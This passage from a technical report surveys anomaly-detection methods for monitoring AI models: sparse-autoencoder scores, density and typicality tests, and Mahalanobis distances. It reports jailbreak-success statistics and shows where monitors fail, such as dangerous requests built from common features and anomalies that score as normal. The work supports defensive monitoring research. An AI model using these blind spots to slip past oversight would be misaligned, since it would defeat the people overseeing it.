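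The top-k variant drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so an engineer can choose the number of active features in advance.

### Why this is not a density

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAEs as a form of sparse coding, which assumes that a sparse combination of hidden variables produced each data point. Taken literally, that assumption does give a probability model. If the strengths are independent and follow an exponential distribution with rate a, and the reconstruction error is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, then

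−log p(h, z) = ‖h − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + a(z₁ + … + z_m) + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE's loss, with λ = 2σ²a. This loss corresponds to the joint density of the activation and one particular list of strengths. Finding the density p(h) would require integrating over every possible list, which an SAE doesn't do. The assumptions are also poor, since exponential variables are never exactly zero and real features tend to occur together.

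An engineer can still build scores from the SAE's output. The simplest are the reconstruction error and the number of active features, although the second is useless with a top-k SAE because it hardly varies.

Another option is to count active features that never fired on the reference set. This needs a lot of reference data, because many features are rare. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features that each fire on one normal token in a million, independently. About 9,050 of them will never fire in a reference set of 100,000 tokens. A new, normal conversation of 1,000 tokens will contain about nine of these "unseen" features.

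Applying the diagonal distance to feature strengths avoids a strict division between seen and unseen features. The distance sums each strength's squared deviation from its reference mean, divided by its reference variance. A feature that fires with strength 1 on a fraction p of reference tokens has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so it adds (1 − p)/p when it fires. For p = 0.001 that is 999, so a few rare features can outweigh all the others. Features that never fired on the reference tokens have zero variance, so the engineer has to set an arbitrary minimum variance for them.

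### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error and feature rarity in what they call an energy score:

F(h) = ‖h − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i fires. The first term rises when the dictionary reconstructs the activation poorly, and the second rises when the reconstruction uses rare features.

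For example, take three features that fire on 50%, 10% and 0.1% of training examples. Their weights in the second term are 0, 2.20 and 6.91. With s = 2, three made-up activations score as follows:

| Activation | Strengths | Squared error | Error term | Feature term | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| Rare feature active | 3, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 6.91 | 7.91 |
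| Badly reconstructed | 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.20 | 7.20 |

The weight is the logarithm of the factor (1 − p)/p used in the diagonal distance, so rare features have a much less extreme effect on the score than they do in that distance. The weight is negative for a feature that fires more than half the time (p > 1/2), so strong activation of such a feature lowers the score.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the energy as a description length, the amount of information needed to write the activation down. In an efficient code, recording that feature i fired takes −log pᵢ, and recording that it didn't takes −log(1 − pᵢ). Each feature that fires therefore adds log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) to the length, compared with not firing. The rare feature in the example adds 6.91 natural units, or about 10 bits.

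The match is exact only if features are independent and every active strength is 1. The error term fits less well. For Gaussian errors spread evenly over d directions, its code length would be about d/2 times the value in the formula, or 2,048 times for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The feature term may therefore dominate the score, which is a reason to check how much each term contributes before adopting it.

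### Typos in a small model and a large one

It is hard to find text that a large language model has certainly never seen. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories with essentially no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text split into tokens. The researchers trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers, then corrupted stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one from a nearby key or changing capitals, with at most one typo per word.

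Putting a typo in every word raised the number of different features active over a story by nearly 30% at layer 6. The average energy rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Style changes also raised it, to 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

When 80% of words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average gave a false positive rate of 2.3% and a recall of 99.8%. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations lowered the false positive rate to 0.2% and the recall to 88.6%. The score's AUROC was 0.999 with typos in 80% of words and 0.815 with typos in 20%. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.762 in the 20% case.

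For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer-19 activations from chatbot conversations. They put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features became active as the typos increased. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by about 10%.

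A 10% increase in the number of distinct active features is easy to see when the same question appears with and without typos. A deployed monitor has no clean copy for comparison, and longer prompts also activate more distinct features, so a monitor based on this count would have to correct for length and perhaps for topic. Llama's energy scores for clean and corrupted stories also overlapped more than GPT-2's, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to Llama's much broader training data.

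### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues next tested Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing. Another language model judged that 4,571 had succeeded and 5,367 had failed. The researchers looked at the activation of the last prompt token, before Llama had written anything.

Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while failed prompts activated 5.3. Some gap is likely because the features were selected using the success labels. Successful prompts also activated more features overall, which is more useful for an unsupervised monitor.

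A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, was then applied to the number of extra active features alone. It flagged 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 32% of failed ones, which is far too many false alarms for a service to act on automatically. Both groups are attacks, so the result doesn't measure how well the score would separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

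The features seem to affect the model's behaviour, though. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned earlier layers so that successful attack prompts produced the average feature strengths of failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 7%, MMLU accuracy changed by only 0.09%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. This worked as a defence but required labelled attacks.

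### Feature patterns in image classifiers

Image classifiers make a different score possible, because each class tends to activate its own set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on four layers of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer and ResNet-50. Their method, SAID, computes the cosine similarity between an image's feature strengths at each layer and the average strengths for the predicted class. It averages these similarities over the layers and flags images with a low average.

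SAID was compared with seven other detectors on eight sets of anomalies. On the vision transformer, its average AUROC was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best competitor, the plain Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, its average was 0.896, against 0.893 for the runner-up, but at a 5% false positive rate it missed 30.5% of anomalies while the runner-up missed 29.3%.

Three of the eight sets (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays) look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without them, SAID's lead on the vision transformer shrinks from 3.0 to 1.4 percentage points, and on ResNet-50 the classifier's largest class score does slightly better than SAID. Some of the gain also comes from using several layers. Adding intermediate layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. It helped nearest-neighbour distance even more, but SAID still performed better overall.

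Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used only the vision transformer's final summary vector, with 768 numbers. Their SAE had 7,680 features, of which 128 could be active. For each class they averaged the strengths over the training images and kept the top 15% of features. They rescaled the image's strengths on those features, and the class averages, to sum to 1, which gives two profiles P and Q. The anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

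s = P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + … + P_L log(P_L/Q_L).

Unfamiliar images tended to activate the usual features of the class the network mistakenly predicted, but more weakly and with a flatter profile. The score measures the change in the profile's shape, not its total strength. It uses only the class's top 15% of features, so a feature that never fired in training can't raise it.

Both studies used the same five sets of natural-image anomalies, which allows a rough comparison:

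| Method on the vision transformer | Average AUROC | Average miss rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| SAID, four layers | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit length | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Class profiles (Oh and colleagues) | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.876 | 43.4% |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.872 | 44.4% |

All the rows except SAID's come from Oh and colleagues. They claim the lowest average miss rate in their main results, but those results leave out Müller and Hein's unit-length distance, which appears only in an appendix and has a lower average miss rate. That distance uses no dictionary or extra layers, yet comes close to SAID. Oh and colleagues chose the dictionary size and k by the miss rate on these same anomalies, so even their 41.0% is probably optimistic. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, their method missed 45.4%, compared with 40.2%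 for the best older method they tested.

The two studies also got different results when they compared feature lists by cosine similarity. It was the best measure Karmacharya and colleagues tried, but it missed 57.5% of anomalies in Oh and colleagues' study. A language-model monitor would have the further difficulty that ordinary conversations don't come with a predicted class.

### When the dictionary has no feature for the anomaly

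An SAE learns features that help reconstruct its training data, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for a new kind of deception that is absent from that data. Broader training data only partly solves this, because dictionary size also limits how many rare concepts an SAE can capture. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites earlier work which found that capturing rare concepts reliably would take a dictionary on the order of billions of features.

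An SAE that lacks features for an anomaly should reconstruct it badly, so the reconstruction error should reveal it. Some evidence for this comes from tests on unfamiliar subject matter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs left more error that a linear function of the activation could predict, which suggests they were missing features they could have learned.

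But a missing feature may not cause a noticeable error. The squared error sums over thousands of coordinates, so dilution can hide a new component, as it does in the Mahalanobis distance. A large dictionary often also contains directions close enough to the new component to represent part of it, which further reduces the increase in error.

Existing features can also respond to different things in new data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took an SAE trained on web text and tested it on other datasets. Some features that responded to formatting or individual bytes in web text responded to whitespace in code, where the dictionary lacked useful structure. A monitor could therefore detect familiar features on unfamiliar input.

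An activation far from normal can also have a small reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows, with experiments on tables and images, that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from all normal data. An SAE can fail in a similar way. If an activation points exactly along a learned feature but is 100 times longer than normal, the SAE can reconstruct it by making the feature's strength 100 times larger. The error may be close to zero, and if the feature fires on half of normal inputs, it adds nothing to the energy either.

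The most worrying case for safety is probably a new combination of common features. A request for a dangerous synthesis might activate common features for chemistry, numbered instructions and a helpful tone. The SAE can reconstruct the activations well, no feature is rare, and the diagonal distance checks each feature separately. Detecting such a request would require modelling which features occur together, and 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs.

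An engineer can fix part of the problem by training the SAE on a mixture of approved data and unreviewed deployment traffic, then using only the approved data to decide which features are normal. If the traffic contains enough examples of a failure, the SAE may learn a feature for it, and that feature will be absent from the reference set. This wouldn't help with the first occurrence of a failure.

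### What the reconstruction error measures

Even on ordinary text, reconstruction error can be partly predicted from the original activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear function to predict the squared length of the error from the activation, and in most layers it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance on held-out text. Predictions of the whole error vector were less accurate, explaining between 15% and 72% of the variance.

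If the squared error is roughly a·h + c, where h is the activation and a is a fixed vector, the score does not behave like a distance. Moving h along a raises the score and moving it the opposite way lowers it, however far h ends up from normal data, whereas the Mahalanobis distance eventually rises in both directions. The linear fit comes from ordinary text and might fail on real anomalies. On normal traffic, though, the score is mostly a projection of the activation onto a fixed direction that nobody chose for its relation to safety.

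Engels and colleagues also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. High error on a token therefore often reflects how hard such tokens are for SAEs in general to reconstruct, and a bigger dictionary would leave many of the same false alarms near the top of the ranking. Earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. For the same reason, a monitor would need to compare tokens at similar positions.

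Detection might improve if the monitor fitted the linear prediction on the reference set and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted error. It would then flag an activation when the SAE reconstructs it worse than similar normal activations. However, this score could miss features absent from the dictionary. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that features the SAE has yet to learn lie mostly in the predictable part, so subtracting it may remove some of the signal. Detection experiments would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

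### Different seeds, different features

Training the same SAE twice with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, can produce very different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Top-k SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

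The choice of k strongly affects feature stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each value of k on a small language model. They called a feature stable if both other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256.

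For anomaly detection, which features fail to reappear matters as much as how many do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. Removing the features that almost never reappeared hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions. Yet a count of unseen features, a diagonal distance and the energy score all give extra weight to rare features, and so to many of the least reproducible ones.

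Totals across features may be more dependable than individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds span much the same region of activation space, even though each SAE divides it differently. Suresh and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiments with three new SAE seeds and got nearly identical distributions of energy scores. Two monitors with matching distributions could still flag different conversations, so an engineer should also check how well their scores agree on each input.

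Another option is to remove unreliable features before scoring. Lim and colleagues predicted feature stability from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, features with closer neighbours were more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

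### Alarms that name features

A high dictionary score is easier for a human reviewer to interpret than a high Mahalanobis distance, because the reviewer can see which features contributed most, read the texts that usually activate them and decide whether the combination makes sense. This requires an extra encoding step for every token monitored. It also works only for the part of a score that comes from features, because reconstruction error has no label for the reviewer to inspect.

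Karmacharya and colleagues tested feature labels on images. For each feature, they showed GPT-5.5 the images that activated it most strongly and asked what those images had in common. They then asked it whether the labels of the features active on a new image matched the image's content. The labels matched normal images more often than anomalous ones, especially in later layers. A mismatch in a later layer can result from a difference that began in an earlier one, so the label may describe a later effect rather than the cause.

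Feature labels can seem more trustworthy than they are. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic methods produced plausible explanations even for SAEs trained on networks with random weights. In their own experiments, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. If an alarm is caused mainly by features for word fragments, capitals or punctuation, a reviewer has some reason to suspect odd formatting, but an attacker can use odd formatting too.

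## Checking that anomalies get the higher scores

A monitor built on any of these models works only if anomalies tend to score higher than normal inputs, and a good fit to the reference set doesn't guarantee that. The ranking can even be reversed, so that the monitor sends reviewers the most ordinary conversations without flagging the anomalous ones.

### Foreign images with a higher density

The best-known reversal comes from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained normalizing flows on one set of images and computed the density the flows assigned to another set. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density.

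| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The gap in the first row is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 coordinates, so a typical house number has about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph, even though the model wasn't trained on house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows made no difference. Images of a single colour had an even higher density than house numbers. However, a flow trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower density than house numbers.

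Kirichenko and colleagues later attributed this failure to the way flows predict pixels from their neighbours. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a simpler statistical explanation: house numbers and photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so they lie inside the photographs' distribution, close to where the density is highest. If that is right, fading an image towards grey should raise its density, and it did. The derivation is only approximate and covers only flows that stretch space equally everywhere, but it doesn't depend on the data being images, so activations that cluster more tightly around the reference mean than normal ones do will also get low anomaly scores.

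### Typical inputs and dense regions

Normal activations from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. In 4,096 dimensions, the density at the mean is e^2,048 times higher than at a typical input, but samples practically never land near it. An activation at the mean would therefore be highly anomalous, yet the Mahalanobis distance would rank it as the most normal activation possible.

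*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes flagging inputs whose −log p is far from its normal average in either direction. Inputs close to that average make up the typical set. For a Gaussian, this method replaces the squared Mahalanobis distance D² with |D² − d|, where d is the number of dimensions.

Suppose a group of anomalies has the same mean as the normal data but a standard deviation 5% smaller in every direction. Its D² averages about 3,697. Ranking by D² gives an AUROC close to 0, while the two-sided score catches about 98% of the group at a 1% false positive rate. Moving the group's centre 20 standard deviations away along one direction adds 400 to the average D², which brings it back to about 4,097. Neither score can then separate the group from normal inputs, although a monitor that measured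 that one direction would catch every member.

The published test works on batches. It averages −log p over M inputs, compares the result with the average over the training set, and sets its threshold by resampling held-out normal data. Nalisnick and colleagues report the share of foreign batches it flagged, with a false positive rate of 2% or less:

| Flow trained on | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
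|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the average density of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average density of held-out faces was, so no threshold could have worked. The overlap between the same two datasets' densities also depends on the model, and is almost complete for a flow trained on faces but smaller for two other generative models.

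A monitor usually has to judge one conversation at a time. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) makes the same point about practical detectors in general. A conversation of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 activations, but neighbouring tokens aren't independent, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that typicality applies to independent draws from one distribution. A typicality test therefore has much less power on one conversation than on 1,000 separate inputs.

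### Correcting for simple inputs

Flat colours and digits on black backgrounds are also both simple. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density across a dozen datasets was below −0.9. The models therefore ranked images almost as a file compressor would, with the most compressible images tending to get the highest densities.

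Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A compressor implicitly assigns a probability to each file, and the fewer bits the compressed file takes, the higher that probability. S is therefore the log of the ratio of an input's density under a general-purpose model, the compressor, to its density under the trained model. An input scores high if the compressor predicts it better than the trained model does. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, it rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with the flow but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with another generative model, PixelCNN++.

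Serrà and colleagues also describe a likelihood-ratio method that Jie Ren and others proposed in 2019. The method trains a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the normal data, so that this model learns the background but little of the content, and then compares the densities from the two models. The background cancels only if both models have learned it equally well.

Both corrections can spoil cases that the plain density handled perfectly. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them on a model trained on pictures of clothing. These are AUROCs:

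| Anomalies | Plain density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Noise is hard to compress, so subtracting its compressed size cancels what made it stand out. An engineer who tested only on handwritten digits would have adopted either correction and made the detector miss some other kind of anomaly.

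*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same bias in diffusion models and also corrects for it with a ratio. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes a second test instead of a correction. A region can have high density but contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny, so the method accepts an input only if its density is high and the local intrinsic dimension around it is large. There is no standard compressor for activations, so the nearest equivalent for a language model is the background density in the relative Mahalanobis distance.

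### A perfect density can still rank anomalies wrongly

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues in four steps that these corrections will still be needed as models improve.

1. The vector that a detector receives is only one description of an underlying event. Whether the event is anomalous depends on the event, not on the description.
2. A continuous, invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information, because anyone can undo it.
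3. Given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should therefore reach the same verdicts before and after such a change.
4. Densities change with the coordinates. As in a flow, stretching the space around a point by some factor divides the density there by that factor.

Suppose the density is 0.4 at point A and 0.1 at point B. If a map expands small volumes around A eightfold and leaves those around B unchanged, the densities become 0.05 and 0.1. B now looks twice as normal as A, although the events themselves are the same.

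A change of coordinates can make density arbitrarily bad at identifying anomalies. In one dimension, replacing the coordinate by its percentile makes the distribution uniform, and a similar construction works in many dimensions. Every point then has a density of exactly 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any point. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for almost any positive score, some change of coordinates turns the density into that score, and it needs to alter only one coordinate. Requiring a well-behaved final distribution doesn't prevent this, because some maps leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly. A flow whose outputs are perfectly Gaussian could therefore still map an anomaly to the centre.

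Their example with coloured pixels does not depend on an unusual map. About 99.9% of the pixels are shades of black, spread over a colour cube with sides of 10 units, and about 0.1% are white, within a cube with sides of 1 unit. The black pixels are a thousand times more common but occupy a thousand times the volume, so the two densities are equal. In an image of 15,625 such pixels, the 16 or so white ones are obvious to any human viewer, but scoring pixels by their true density would not single them out.

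### Does a fixed representation solve the problem?

An engineer could reject the third step because monitors use the representation fixed by the network, not arbitrary coordinates. Training has shaped that representation to reflect meaning, so distances in it may be a sensible guide to what is anomalous. Linear changes of coordinates also do not change the ranking.

This narrows the problem, and some evidence supports it. The flows that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted to a classifier's features detected foreign images far better than flows fitted to pixels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) also fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where the model assigned low density.

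But Le Lan and Dinh point out that their construction works even if each axis measures something relevant, because a map can distort each axis separately. The log-normal example from the discussion of flows is a mild case. The values 0.135 and 1 have equal densities, but after taking logarithms the second is about seven times as dense as the first. For a quantity such as the length of a delay, either scale would be reasonable. The same issue arises within neural networks, since successive layers are nonlinear transformations of much the same information. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best layer for a Mahalanobis distance depended on the anomaly.

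Li and colleagues also tested density directly on features. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit to the normal data steadily worsened. So even in a fixed and useful representation, the model with the higher likelihood can be worse at detecting anomalies.

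Density ratios don't depend on the coordinates, because the map changes both densities by the same factor at each point. If a background density is 0.2 at both A and B, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. After the eightfold stretch, the background densities are 0.025 and 0.2, and the ratios are still 2 and 0.5. However, someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing where anomalies will appear. Le Lan and Dinh think it is better to make that guess openly than to hide it in the choice of coordinates, and the experiments above support their view.

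### When length does the work

The evidence from language models is more recent. Saghir tested anomaly scores on models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, mainly the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The main score is a Mahalanobis distance over nine numbers that summarise how a text's activation vectors change from layer to layer. These include how far the vectors turn between adjacent layers and how their spread across tokens grows. Each reference set held 200 to 250 normal texts. The nine numbers are a much smaller representation than a full residual stream, so the results are more a reason for caution about distance scores in general than a measurement of any full-size monitor.

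The anomalies in the first four tasks were spam messages, jailbreak prompts, toxic chat messages and hateful tweets. Anomalous texts were often much longer than normal ones, with spam messages averaging 2.34 times the length. To check whether the scores merely reflected length, Saghir sorted texts into ten bins by token count, drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin, and recomputed the AUROC on this sample. The table compares the distance with Input-D²H, a score adapted from a hallucination detector. Input-D²H measures how widely token vectors spread within a layer and how far their average moves between layers.

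| Anomalies | Input-D²H | Input-D²H, lengths matched | Distance | Distance, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Toxic chat | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Input-D²H looked like the better of the two spam detectors, but nearly all of its success disappeared once message lengths were matched. An operator can flag long messages by counting tokens instead. The distance still detected spam and jailbreaks when lengths were matched, so length wasn't its main signal there.

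Only 30% of the spam-task texts remained after matching by length, because many spam messages were longer than almost any normal one. The matched figure therefore applies only to lengths that both groups share. Matching by length also doesn't remove other differences between sources. The benign prompts and the jailbreaks came from different collections, so the 0.850 may partly reflect differences in style unrelated to jailbreaking.

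### Useful features with a backward score

Length matching didn't fix the distance on toxic chat and hateful tweets, where anomalies scored lower than normal texts. The nine numbers did contain relevant information. On held-out tweets with matched lengths, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance, using the same nine numbers, got 0.444. For toxic chat, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457. Neither classifier is good, but both rank in the right direction. (The 95% interval for the distance was 0.405 to 0.492 on tweets. On toxic chat it was 0.374 to 0.540, which includes chance.)

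The explanation is the split between centre and spread that came up in the discussion of high dimensions. Let ν be a group's centre and C its covariance, and let μ and Σ describe the reference set. The group's average squared distance is exactly the centre term plus the spread term:

(ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C).

The table shows each term's value for the anomalies minus its value for the normal texts, on held-out data with matched lengths. The last row is for Civil Comments, a set of online comments. Saghir fixed the whole procedure for this set before extracting any test features.

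| Anomalies | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Toxic comments | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

In every row, the anomalies' centre is farther from the reference mean than the normal texts' centre is. Toxic and hateful texts still score lower than normal texts because they vary less. The same effect occurred with images, where house numbers sat inside the distribution of photographs, and here it occurs in a language model.

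The last column shows the results after Saghir scaled each anomaly's distance from the anomalies' centre by a common factor, so that the anomalies scattered as widely as the normal texts. For hateful tweets, the factor was about 1.12. The two clearest reversals disappeared, but spam detection got worse because wide scatter had been helping it. The changes for jailbreaks and toxic comments were too small to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment, the toxic comments' average squared distance was above that of normal texts, yet their AUROC stayed below 0.5, because AUROC depends on how often an anomaly scores higher than a normal text rather than on average distance.

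An operator can't use this adjustment, because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Saghir also tried remedies that need only normal data. A typicality-style score, which flags unusually small distances as well as large ones, raised the AUROC on toxic comments from 0.468 to 0.502, but in a related test it lowered jailbreak detection from 0.748 to 0.666 and spam detection from 0.831 to 0.691. Scaling to unit length, which worked well for Müller and Hein, raised the AUROC on toxic comments from 0.467 to 0.521, but the interval still included chance. Choosing the score's direction from labelled validation examples raised the average over the first four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but the monitor is then no longer unsupervised.

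### How common the reversals are

Reversals depend much more on the anomaly than on the model. Across five language models and the first four tasks, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons and was at chance in the other. Toxicity isn't the only cause of reversals. Saghir tested ironic tweets with another procedure fixed in advance, and they also tended to get the lower scores, with an AUROC of 0.435 against 0.614 for a classifier trained on labelled data.

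Ten other evaluations showed no significant reversal. In five, the distance ranked anomalies correctly:

- encyclopedia topics (DBpedia), 0.792;
- prompt injections, 0.711;
- news topics, 0.687;
- harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 0.623;
- Amazon reviews, 0.566.

The other five were inconclusive, with AUROCs between 0.460 and 0.556. One of them had only 14 matched texts per group, so its interval ran from 0.376 to 0.801.

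The small set of nine numbers doesn't fully explain the reversal either. Saghir also averaged the full final-layer vectors over each text and scored the distance to the ten nearest normal texts. Spam detection improved to 0.891, but toxic chat fell to 0.302, a far worse reversal. A larger representation can therefore improve the ranking or reverse it further.

### Near and far anomalies

Benchmark designers often divide anomalies into near and far, as the OpenOOD suite does for its image tests. Near anomalies, such as photographs of a new but similar class, resemble the normal data, while far anomalies, such as handwritten digits among photographs, are obviously different. An average over both kinds can be misleading because far anomalies are easy to detect and a researcher can add any number of them. NINCO, the cleaned image set from Müller and Hein's tests, addresses the separate problem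 of mislabelled anomalies.

Results on text span a similar range. Using nearest neighbours on final-layer vectors, Saghir got an AUROC of 0.904 for detecting sports stories among world news, 0.668 for requests outside an assistant's scope, and 0.573 for unfamiliar kinds of banking request among familiar ones. Method rankings also change between datasets. Saghir cites NLP-ADBench, a text benchmark in which no single method was best across all eight datasets.

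Li and colleagues separated two causes of the difficulty in detecting near anomalies by using an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both the normal and the anomalous images. They attribute the oracle's errors to features that don't distinguish the two groups, and no score over those features is likely to do much better. On a difficult set of near anomalies for ImageNet, this error was still over 5 percentage points of AUROC for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The second cause is that some directions in the features are irrelevant to telling the groups apart. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular anomaly set raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but made detection worse on other sets.

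Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a density measures how common the input x is among normal inputs. The probability that x is out of distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), which can't be determined from p(x) alone. In their simplest example, normal data and anomalies follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean of the normal data at minus infinity fits the data as badly as possible, yet it reaches about 0.921, the best achievable, because it ranks larger values as more anomalous.

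Using the classifier's own uncertainty instead does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on two out-of-distribution datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, uncertainty scores missed more than 92% of the examples from each.

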